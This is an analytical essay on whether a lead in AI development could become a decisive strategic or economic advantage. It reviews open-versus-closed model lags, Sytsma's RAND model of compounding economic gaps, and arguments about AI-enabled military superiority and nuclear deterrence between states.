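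Kokotajlo replied that investors or a parent company can fund a secretive project for years. DeepMind had never made a profit when he wrote. A government could fund one for longer by taxing a booming economy. Another commenter suggested a compromise in which the leader sells its AI's services without revealing how the AI works, as Google does with its search engine. Christiano agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others and win a war easily, and that this would take less time as progress accelerated. He still doubted that a company could do the same.

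The leading AI companies have since adopted the compromise of selling access to their models while keeping the weights and much of their method secret. The cost of the work supports Christiano. Anthropic alone raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. A company that needs that much money can hardly stop selling for three years. But it can sell one model and hold back a better one, as Anthropic did when it kept its Mythos model off the market from February to June 2026 while selling others.

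### The mistake in the 2019 argument

Kokotajlo withdrew his main argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021; DSA means "decisive strategic advantage") because he had confused a lead counted in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. When everyone innovates ten times as fast, a leader needs ten times as many secrets to stay the same number of years ahead.

The table shows the problem for a leader with 300 secret ideas in a world that originally finds 100 a year. It assumes that 3,000 secret ideas, or 30 years' worth at the original pace, would be decisive.

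| Pace of research | New ideas per year | Lead from 300 secret ideas | Lead from 3,000 secret ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 3 years | 30 years |
| 10 times as fast | 1,000 | 3.6 months | 3 years |
| 100 times as fast | 10,000 | 11 days | 3.6 months |

As Kokotajlo said, the lead needed shrinks from 30 years to 3 years or 3.6 months. But the lead that the leader already has shrinks by the same factor, so the leader still needs ten times as many secrets as it has.

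He compares the projects to two cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but they stay three seconds apart. This happens if every project relies entirely on its own discoveries. If 90 percent of the leader's progress comes from published work, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only slightly, and the time between them shrinks dramatically. Keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead in the twentieth century.

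Kokotajlo still believes that a short lead could be decisive if the leader could keep it, and that leads of a few months to a few years are common. Doing a large share of the world's research in secret would make a lead last. He guesses that 30 percent of the important research, done in one company at the start of a transition lasting several years, would probably be enough.

The table's numbers only partly support this guess. At ten times the original pace, a company that found 300 of the world's 1,000 new ideas each year would need nine years to go from 300 secrets to 3,000, even if its closest rival kept no secrets. At 100 times the original pace, it would need 11 months. Both times would be shorter if the secrets sped up the company's own research, and longer if rivals had secrets too.

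### How far ahead the leaders are now

Amodei (2026) argues for slowing AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He says American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, WSOC-TV reports. As the head of Anthropic, he can see its unreleased models, but he is also comparing his own company with its competitors.

Outsiders have better data on the gap between closed models, which their owners keep on private servers, and open-weight models, which anyone can download. Nearly all the best open-weight models are Chinese, so this gap is also a rough guide to China's position.

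In December 2026, the engineer Sebastian Raschka measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones, as described in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when the first closed model with at least the same score went on sale to when the open model's weights became public. He used one fixed version of an Artificial Analysis index, because the firm often changes the tests in its main index. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in mid-2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026. Amazon's Ergo was 175 days behind.

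Other methods give similar results. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its capabilities index. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, estimated the lag at 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Raschka's figures are a small test of Kokotajlo's comparison to two cars. AI progress sped up between 2024 and 2026, and the lag in days shows no clear trend. That looks more like two cars with their own engines than two cars in a strong wind, though a handful of models is too few to be sure.

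### Why the measurements disagree

Even for a single model, the lag depends on which dates the analyst compares. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, which has about the same score, so the lag between releases was 64 days. On 3 December, Kimi was still the best open-weight model and Claude Fable 5.1 had been out for 93 days, so the lag measured on that date was 93 days.

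Counting from a model's announcement instead of the release of its weights can reverse which of two models came first. Meta took 96 days to release the weights of Llama 3.1 after announcing the model, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*. Llama 3.1 trailed a closed model by 71 days in Raschka's data, but it would be 25 days ahead if counted from its announcement. The announcement date is misleading because Meta was still training the model at the time.

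All these figures give the age of the closed model that the follower has just matched, but the best closed model may be much stronger. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) makes this point about GLM-5.2, which scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index in June, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier. By then, Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60. On 3 December, Raschka's index stood at 368 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 337 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The full length of Fable 5.2's lead will be known only when an open-weight model reaches 368.

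Release dates understate a lead when the leading company holds its model back. Suppose a company finishes a model in February and sells it from June, and a rival finishes an equally good one in August and sells it immediately. Their release dates are two months apart, but the first company had the capability six months earlier and could use it for research throughout that time. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei has said that Anthropic probably gave up much of a several-month lead by holding Mythos back. Delays like this may explain why he thinks America's lead over China is longer than release dates suggest.

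The measured lag depends as much on the choice of test as on the choice of date. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on tests with public questions and by 8 to 10 months on tests with private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably the better guide. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, objects to any single number because it doesn't show which capabilities open models have matched.

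Gaps in points are harder still to interpret. Mozilla's figure for the average gap between closed and open-weight models fell from 8 percentage points in January 2024 to almost nothing in February 2025, then rose to 3.3, according to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*. On a test with a maximum score of 100, the gap has to shrink as the leader nears the top, even if the follower is still as many months behind. Trends can mislead too. By Mozilla's estimate, the length of the tasks that open-weight models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates held, open-weight models would take the lead in about a year, which few people expect.

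A follower also needs the hardware to run what it has copied. Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 AI chips. The best open-weight model that fits on one server scores 10 points below the top. A large Chinese company may lag by four months, but a small country without a data centre is much further behind.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

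On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The company wanted to improve its security and the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits human values and intentions). Amodei called the delay substantial because leads are so short.

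Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The delay is probably real, though, because Anthropic had already told investors in its prospectus in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

The six-week delay may push back dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives the group's median estimate as only two to three days, but thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues, and Amodei says smaller-scale work will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

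Anthropic will also experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. Lifland estimates that doing this throughout the transition would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The waits have more effect than the training delay because they apply to every new model.

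How much a six-week delay to its next product matters to Anthropic depends on which lead it wants to protect. If it is 90 days ahead of its closest rival, the delay uses up nearly half of that lead. If the lead that matters is in automating research, and Lifland's estimate is about right, the delay uses up around 3 percent.

### What present leads would be worth

The last table applies Kokotajlo's 30-year standard to present leads. For each lead, it shows how many times faster change would have to be than in the industrial era to make that lead decisive.

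| Lead | Speed-up needed |
|---|---|
| 3 months (roughly, between leading American companies) | 120 times |
| 4 months (closed over open-weight models) | 90 times |
| 6 months (American over Chinese models, low estimate) | 60 times |
| 12 months (American over Chinese models, high estimate) | 30 times |

Christiano's forecast was 10 to 100 times. Even at the top of that range, a three-month lead between American companies would be too short, but the American lead over China could be decisive in the upper part of the range. This assumes the leads stay as long as they are now while progress accelerates. The pace is already rising. The evaluation group METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WSOC-TV reports.

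However fast research becomes, a three-month lead leaves only three months for everything else. Cortés took two years to conquer the Aztecs, and Britain took 14 months to build one battleship in a hurry. An owner of the first general AI who needed new factories would probably run out of time, but one who could win with software alone might not.

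## When a lead grows by itself and when it shrinks

A three-month lead is worth much more if it will soon be six months than if it will soon be one month. A lead shrinks when followers copy the leader, and it can grow when the leader reinvests what it earns from being ahead. Tobias Sytsma models both effects in one set of equations in *Decisive Economic Advantage* (RAND, February 2026).

A decisive economic advantage concerns income, unlike Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. A country could have a decisive economic advantage and still be unable or unwilling to dominate anyone. Sytsma also argues that a country could gain one without AI that improves itself.

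### The equations

The model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs, and assumes that AI can do any work a person can. It tracks five gaps: technology (*x*), use of AI across the economy (*z*), AI hardware (*h*), other capital such as buildings and machines (*k*), and output per person (*y*). Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means they are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much.

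Change in *x* per year = *φ* + *λ*₁*x* + *βz*

Change in *z* per year = *ξ* + *ρx* + *λ*₂*z* − *τ* × (*z* − *h*, if positive)

Change in *h* per year = *ψ* + *μy* + *λ*₃*h*

*y* = *αk* + (1 − *α*)(*x* + *z*)

Change in *k* per year = *δ*(*y* − *k*)

If the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware can run, *h* replaces *z* in the first and fourth equations. Sytsma also runs a version in which capital adjusts instantly, so *k* always equals *y* and the last equation is no longer needed.

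| Symbol | Meaning | Range | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *λ*₁ | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth: negative if copying wins, positive if AI improves AI | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research goes out of date (low end); assumptions about self-improving AI (high end) |
| *λ*₂ | Speed at which the follower catches up in using AI | −0.36 to −0.09 | Spread of smartphones |
| *λ*₃ | Speed at which the follower catches up in hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 | Time needed to build chip factories and data centres |
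| *β* | How much wider use improves the technology | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| *ρ* | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 | No precedent |
| *τ* | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 | No precedent |
| *μ* | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI hardware spending of 0.3 to 10 percent of output |
| *α* | Capital's share of income | 0.3 | National statistics |
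| *δ* | Yearly depreciation of capital | 0.07 to 0.12 | National statistics |
| *φ*, *ξ*, *ψ* | The leader's temporary advantages in technology, use and hardware | 0 to 1 each | No precedent |

A gap halves in 2.3 years at a decay rate of −0.30 and in 7.7 years at −0.09. The parameter *η* is the productivity of an AI worker relative to a person, and ranges from 1 to 16. It doesn't appear separately because it is part of the definition of *z*. The upper value of 16 assumes that an AI works about four times as many hours as a person and is up to four times as efficient.

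### When hardware is plentiful

Once the leader's temporary advantages have faded, and if it has all the hardware it wants, only two equations determine whether the gap grows:

Change in *x* = *λ*₁*x* + *βz*

Change in *z* = *ρx* + *λ*₂*z*

Better technology leads to wider use, which produces data and experience that improve the technology, but copying narrows both gaps. If *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are both negative, the gap widens when *βρ* is greater than *λ*₁*λ*₂ and closes when it is smaller. If *λ*₁ is positive, the gap always widens, because *λ*₁*λ*₂ is then negative and *βρ* can't be negative.

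Sytsma illustrates this with scenarios. In the "scaling wall", AI progress stalls and followers copy quickly. Both decay rates are −0.25, *β* is 0.05 and *ρ* is 0.1. The gap closes because *βρ* (0.005) is less than the product of the decay rates (0.0625). In the "development flywheel", both decay rates are −0.2, but *β* and *ρ* are both 0.9, so *βρ* (0.81) exceeds the product of the decay rates (0.04) and the gap widens.

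Suppose the leader starts 28 percent ahead in both technology and use. If capital adjusts immediately, the leader's output per person is 1.65 times the follower's. The table shows how that ratio changes.

| Years | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 1 | 1.52 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 1.34 | 59 |
| 5 | 1.23 | 16 million |

The last figure is absurd because it assumes that the logarithm of the ratio keeps growing by a fixed percentage forever. Sytsma notes that the gap would settle at a large but finite size if catching up became easier as the follower fell further behind. The equations are more useful for telling whether a gap will grow or shrink than for predicting its size.

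### When hardware is scarce

A leader that keeps using more AI will eventually run short of chips, data centres or electricity. The feedback then has to go through income. The leader earns more, buys more hardware, uses more AI, learns from that use and earns more again. Within the ranges in the table, if *λ*₁ is negative, the gap widens when

*βμ* > *λ*₁(*λ*₃ + *μ*)

With mid-range values of 0.5 for *β*, −0.235 for *λ*₃ and −0.15 for *λ*₁, the gap widens only if *μ* is above about 0.054. This value of *λ*₁ is halfway between no copying and the fastest copying Sytsma allows. Sytsma matches *μ* to the share of national output that goes into AI hardware, so the leader would have to spend more than 5 percent of its output on AI hardware. World spending on cloud infrastructure was about 0.4 percent of world output in late 2025. Even spending of $1 trillion a year would be only about 3 percent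 of American output.

The development flywheel also passes this test, at 0.09 against 0.02, but the gap grows much more slowly. If the leader in the earlier example is also 28 percent ahead in hardware, it needs about 13 years to become a hundred times as rich per person, compared with just over three years when hardware is plentiful.

A hardware shortage can also turn a growing lead into a shrinking one. In Sytsma's "stable gap" scenario, the gap would grow with plentiful hardware (0.08 against 0.0225) but slowly closes when hardware is scarce (0.01 against 0.015). A follower in that position is safer while the leader can't get enough chips.

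Slow investment delays the result but doesn't make a widening gap close. If the gaps in technology and use add up to 0.5, the leader's income is at first 42 percent higher than the follower's and ends up 65 percent higher once capital has adjusted. Half of that adjustment takes 8 to 14 years, which gives the follower time to respond.

### The simulations

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, picking every uncertain parameter at random from its range, with all values equally likely. The leader's temporary advantages lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. Capital adjusted quickly in half the runs and slowly in the other half.

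He paid special attention to runs in which the leader's output per person reached a hundred times the follower's. If the two start equal, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years to reach that ratio. Because the ratio is per person, a leader with America's population would have about 24 times the total output of a follower with China's.

| Length of head start | Gap closes | Gap widens, but stays below 100 to 1 | Gap reaches 100 to 1 |
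|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

The length of the head start hardly changes how often the gap closes, because the feedbacks determine whether the gap grows or shrinks. But a longer head start does make a widening gap larger by year 20. Fast investment has a similar effect, raising the share of runs that reach a hundredfold gap from 47 to 54 percent.

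Sytsma counts all the widening runs as decisive economic advantages. This stretches the term, since the leader in the middle group was on average only about 30 percent richer per person after 20 years.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent included self-reinforcing AI progress, meaning a positive *λ*₁. Another 80 reached it by reinvesting income in hardware, and only two through the development flywheel alone, because wider use usually runs into a hardware shortage first. *Decisive Economic Advantage* reports a median time to a hundredfold gap of 14.5 years without self-reinforcing progress and about 10 years with it, though some runs with it took only three.

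### What the follower can do

Sytsma then repeated the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap, but had the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to chips and supply chains and slows its research. In "ecosystem containment", it uses technical standards, government purchasing rules and limits on platforms to keep the leader's AI out of other countries. The table shows how often each response kept the gap below hundredfold until year 20.

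| Response | With self-reinforcing AI progress | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

Denial works better because it weakens several feedbacks at once. When strong denial failed to prevent the hundredfold gap, it still delayed it by an average of 1.3 years if progress was self-reinforcing and 6.9 years if it was not.

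The right-hand column also shows a problem with defining a decisive economic advantage as one that the follower's realistic responses can't undo. If strong denial is realistic, 93 percent of the advantages in that column were not decisive, even though the leader was already five times as rich when the follower acted.

Strong denial may not be realistic, however. Export controls on chips are mainly a tool of the country that leads in chips. A follower could use export controls only if it controlled something the leader needed, as China does with refined rare earths. The simulations also leave out how denial would hurt the follower and how the leader would retaliate.

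Denial rarely worked against self-reinforcing progress, partly because Sytsma made it weak. Its three strengths lower *λ*₁ by 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06. Because *λ*₁ can be as high as 0.50, those cuts would make only 4, 8 and 12 percent of its positive values negative, close to the 3, 6 and 12 percent of runs in which denial worked. The results therefore provide little evidence about a response that could cut *λ*₁ by 0.3, such as an enforced agreement to pause AI research.

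Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That seems right for self-reinforcing progress, since strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap in about 25 percent of those runs when it began early. The case is weaker for the other runs, where strong denial worked about as well at a fivefold gap as at smaller ones, and three times as often as weak denial. Those figures come from only about 80 runs, so each run changes them by more than a percentage point.

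### How much depends on one range

The finding that half the runs reached a hundredfold gap depends heavily on the range for *λ*₁. Sytsma drew *λ*₁ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, and 62.5 percent of that range is positive. A positive *λ*₁ makes the gap widen whatever the other parameters are, so his choice of range ensured that the gap would widen in more than three-fifths of the runs. The gap closed in more than half of the remaining runs.

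Drawing *β* and *ρ* evenly between 0 and 1 also favours divergence. If hardware were always plentiful, the gap would widen in about 86 percent of the draws with a negative *λ*₁. Nobody has measured *β* or *ρ*, so the even spread is an assumption too.

About 2,500 runs should have had a positive *λ*₁, and 1,942 of them, or 78 percent, reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so did, which is about 5 percent. Readers can combine these two rates with their own estimate of how likely self-reinforcing progress is.

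| Chance that *λ*₁ is positive | Chance of a hundredfold gap within 20 years |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 42% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% |

If the follower copies each improvement quickly enough, AI progress can speed up everywhere while the technology gap closes. The chance of an intelligence explosion is therefore not the same as the chance that *λ*₁ is positive.

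The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a short calculation based on Eth and Davidson's estimates for Forethought. If software efficiency doubles every six months, it grows at a logarithmic rate of 1.4 a year. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes this four times as fast, that half of the extra progress matters for the quality of the technology, and that a quarter of that stays with the leader instead of spreading:

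0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 = 0.53

Sytsma rounds this down to 0.50. Estimates that better algorithms account for 40 to 60 percent of AI progress give the half some support, but he offers no evidence for the quarter. If the leader kept a twentieth instead, the limit would be about 0.1, and if it kept half, the limit would be about 1.

Another problem is that the calculation measures how fast the technology gap grows, not *λ*₁, which the model multiplies by the existing gap. Suppose a leader is 28 percent ahead in technology. If the gap grows by 0.5 a year, the leader is about 190 times ahead after ten years. If *λ*₁ is 0.5, the leader is more than ten quadrillion times ahead. The calculation therefore can't justify the upper end of the range, which produces the most extreme results.

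The lower limit of Sytsma's range may be wrong as well. Even the fastest copying in that range takes more than two years to halve a technology gap, but a company can train a model on a rival's answers in much less time.

### What the model leaves out

Most of the limits Sytsma lists lead the model to overstate the likelihood or size of a widening gap. It assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work. In a version where people are still needed for some tasks, extra AI adds less to output while its use is small, so the income gap grows more slowly. The model also keeps every feedback equally strong for 20 years, although Sytsma expects copying to speed up when the gap is large.

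The model also leaves out trade. If the leader sells AI services to the follower, the follower gets some of the benefit and has less reason to build its own. And because the model has only two sides, a third country can't help the follower or join the leader. The model therefore can't test Davidson's argument that the rest of the world could outgrow a country that tried to act alone.

The model also leaves out other factors that could widen or narrow the gap. Skilled people might move to the richer country, which would widen it. Monopolies could slow the leader's use of AI by charging high prices, or they could use the profits to pay for more research. The model also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their owners want. If the leader lost control of its AI, being ahead might be a disadvantage.

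### Signs that a lead is compounding

The size of a lead doesn't show whether it is growing or shrinking, so an observer needs to measure the same gap in the same way at least twice. Sytsma recommends tracking the feedbacks themselves: how fast AI use is spreading, how much income goes into hardware, and how much models improve through use.

The most important feedback is AI's contribution to AI research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) says that measuring this contribution gives the most direct evidence of whether progress could speed up sharply. It also warns that research may need more automation just to maintain its current pace, so a rise in automation doesn't prove that progress is accelerating.

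Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 measures, and four of them are especially useful here:

- the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a given score;
- the share of a company's computing power that goes to its own AI workers;
- computing's share of research spending;
- the number of human researchers.

If AI is taking over research, the first three should rise and the fourth should fall. But each can also change for other reasons. Higher chip prices raise computing's share of spending, for example, and a company short of money may lay off researchers even if AI can't replace them.

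Companies hold most of these data. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report some of the data to governments in confidence, perhaps as industry totals. These totals would show whether research was becoming automated, but an observer would need separate figures for the leader and the follower to see who was pulling ahead. If the leader halves the computing needed for a given score every six months and the follower does so every seven, the leader becomes 4 times as efficient in a year and the follower 3.3 times. The ratio of the leader's efficiency to the follower's therefore grows by 22 percent.

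The next table lists public evidence on each feedback. Closed models are again a rough proxy for the United States, the leader, and open-weight models for China, the follower.

| Feedback | What to track | Recent readings |
|---|---|---|
| Technology gap on itself (*λ*₁) | The follower's lag on a fixed test | Epoch AI: about 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in May 2026. Raschka: 95 days in mid-2026 and 64 days in November |
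| Better technology on use (*ρ*) | Shares of use and revenue | Tom's Hardware: closed models took 96 percent of revenue on the marketplace OpenRouter in mid-2025, but eight of its ten most-used models in August 2026 were open-weight |
| Catching up in use (*λ*₂) | Adoption by firms | Business Standard: 73 percent of large enterprises had adopted closed models and 57 percent open ones |
| Use on technology (*β*) | Whether the most-used models improve fastest | No public measure |
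| Income on hardware (*μ*) | Spending on chips and data centres as a share of output | About 0.4 percent of world output in late 2025, counting all cloud infrastructure |

The first row shows how hard it is to tell whether a lead is growing. Taken literally, Epoch AI's two figures mean the lag grew at a rate of nearly 50 percent a year, about the top of Sytsma's range for *λ*₁, while Raschka's show it falling by a third in a few months. Neither pair establishes a trend, because Epoch AI's figures are rounded averages over different periods and Raschka's are for single models. The lag also varies by field. In October 2026 Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in cybersecurity.

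The second row shows why a follower can keep up in technology and still fall behind in income. Open-weight models are popular partly because they are cheap, so their makers earn little to spend on chips. Sytsma similarly argues that DeepSeek's efficient methods helped to close the capability gap but did not give China as many data centres as the United States. The revenue figures may not reflect the whole market, because they are more than a year old and OpenRouter serves mostly developers.

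None of these readings shows that the American lead is compounding. The evidence would be much stronger if the lag on a fixed test and the leader's shares of revenue and new computing power all rose together for a year or more, because several of the feedbacks would then probably be operating at once.

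## Turning a lead into control over rivals

Even an enormous lead in output or military strength may not give a leader control over its rivals. The United States and South Korea together produce about 1,000 times as much as North Korea, yet they haven't been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Mateusz, in an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis, cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars the United States failed to win despite being much stronger. Iraq is the weakest of these examples, because American forces overthrew its government in three weeks in 2003, though they then spent years fighting for control of the country.

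The advantage a leader needs depends on what it wants to control. Stopping a rival from building better AI takes less power than dictating its foreign policy, and far less than governing its people. As pimpale notes, a treaty with strong enough penalties could halt rivals' AI development.

### Aschenbrenner's argument from the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for a military advantage in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists, who would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares such a lead to the Gulf War of 1991, in which an American-led coalition had technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's. Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, lost more than 3,000 tanks and 20,000 to 50,000 soldiers in a 100-hour ground war, while the coalition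 lost 31 tanks and 292 people. Aschenbrenner concludes that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improved very quickly.

If military technology advanced ten times as fast as usual, matching the coalition's advantage would take a lead of two to three years, which is in the upper part of his range. A one-year lead would be enough only if the technology advanced 20 to 30 times as fast as usual.

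Technology was also only one reason the coalition won the Gulf War with so few casualties. The political scientist Stephen Biddle pointed out in 1996 that American marines in much older tanks also had very few losses. He argued that new weapons did so much damage because Iraqi troops made serious mistakes. Before the ground war, the coalition spent months moving troops to the region and more than five weeks bombing. Although the coalition freed Kuwait, Saddam Hussein ruled Iraq for another 12 years.

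Iraq had no nuclear weapons, which is the most important difference from China or Russia. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome nuclear weapons as well. He argues that AI could find and disable a rival's nuclear forces before anyone used them, and that robot factories could build enough interceptors to stop whatever was left.

### Whether AI could defeat a nuclear deterrent

A country deters nuclear attack if enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to do terrible damage in return. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), compares war without nuclear weapons to wrestling, where the stronger side usually wins. He compares a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side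 that cares more about the outcome can win even if it is much weaker.

In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment described three ways to defeat a deterrent.

| Route | How AI might help | What would still be hard |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy the weapons first | Finding submarines and mobile launchers in large amounts of data | The attacker must find all of them at once, and decoys are cheap |
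| Block the order to retaliate | More capable cyberattacks | States have backup systems, and British submarines carry sealed orders in case the government is destroyed |
| Stop the missiles in flight | Better tracking and cheaper interceptors | Decoys cost less than interceptors, and missiles are not the only means of delivery |

An attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each of 50 targets would destroy all 50 only 61 percent of the time, if the chances are independent. A single submarine that survived could carry as many as 200 warheads. The attacker also can't rehearse the operation, because a realistic test would look like the start of a war. Winter-Levy mentions American missile defence plans that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

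Experts disagree about whether an attack on a nuclear arsenal has to be perfect to be useful. Most academics think that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal achieves little, because the remaining 10 percent would still devastate the attacker. But American policy has long treated losing two cities as very different from losing 20. On that view, AI could make nuclear threats more believable well before it made a perfect strike possible.

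*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a mathematical study of the race to general AI, gives a formula for when a first strike is worthwhile:

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

*V* is the smallest prize that would justify the strike, *π* is the chance that it destroys the rival's arsenal, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of attacking. In the table, *D* is 100 and *I* is 1.

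| Chance of destroying the arsenal | Prize needed to justify a strike |
|---|---|
| 10% | 910 |
| 50% | 102 |
| 90% | 12 |
| 99% | 2 |

AI could therefore gradually weaken deterrence without ever making a strike safe. In practice, a leader wouldn't know *π*, and an AI would estimate it using simulations that nobody could check.

Fearon concludes that general AI won't end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers unless it can control the minds of a country's leaders or officers, which he considers fanciful. He also doubts there is much point in trying to define abilities nobody can yet conceive of. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. They suggest that people speculating about how a superintelligence might disarm them could be like gorillas wondering how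 humans might defeat them.

Fearon's argument is convincing for AI that is somewhat better than people, because he describes specific obstacles that intelligence alone doesn't remove. It is weaker for AI far beyond human ability, because it assumes people have already thought of all the methods that matter.

Rapid progress could open a temporary gap in a country's defences. According to Winter-Levy, the American navy tracked Soviet submarines quite well at times between the 1960s and the 1980s, though never well enough to destroy them all. A sudden improvement in software could again make a rival's submarines easier to track, and the rival might not notice, because the attacker would be analysing data it already collected. Submarines also take a long time to replace. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that construction of the first American Columbia-class submarine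 began in 2020 and should finish in 2031. But within weeks, a threatened country could deploy decoys or start moving its launchers more often, even without advanced AI.

The need for secrecy also limits how a leader can use such an ability. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which work as threats, from covert ones, which stop working once others know about them. If a leader revealed that it could find a rival's submarines, the rival would change how it hid them. The ability might therefore be useful for a surprise attack but of little use for blackmail.

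### The time it takes to build forces

A superintelligence could design a weapon long before its owner had any to use. Fearon points out that a design becomes a working force only after people have built factories, trained units and settled thousands of details that organisations disagree about. If a weapon takes five years to design and five to build, designing it ten times as fast cuts the total from 10 years to 5.5. To finish in one year, the owner would also have to build it ten times as fast.

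Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build more robots. He thinks growth could reach tens of percent a year and leave rivals far behind within a decade. But a decade is much longer than the leads he calls decisive. If the leader grew by 30 percent in a year while its rival grew by 3 percent, the leader's output would rise by only 26 percent relative to the rival's.

A leader with a one-year advantage would therefore have to rely mostly on software and the weapons it already had. Better intelligence, planning and cyberattacks could make those weapons and forces much more effective, especially against a country without nuclear weapons. But the defender would have forces too. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to prepare to withstand a rival's AI-enabled forces, whoever wins the race. A country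 that is behind could prepare in the same way.

### Coalitions of weaker countries

Weaker countries can pool their computing power, share intelligence and refuse to supply the leader. They can also extend nuclear protection to one another. A leader that planned to disarm one nuclear power would have to consider how the others would react, and might have to disarm them at the same time. If it had a 90 percent chance of disarming each of three rivals, it would have only a 73 percent chance of disarming all three.

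But a coalition may not form in time. Each member would prefer the others to take the risks, and the leader can offer some of them a better deal. Aschenbrenner wants the United States to make such an offer once it is clearly winning. It would promise not to interfere in its rivals' affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, they would accept safety rules and limits on dangerous technology.

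Rivals might well accept if they had no hope of catching up, and the leader would gain control over AI without a war. But they would have little means of holding the leader to its side of the deal. China would have to believe that the United States would never destroy China's deterrent, despite being able to. China could trust the deal more if it kept a working deterrent, but then the American advantage would not be decisive.

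### Sabotage before the lead is complete

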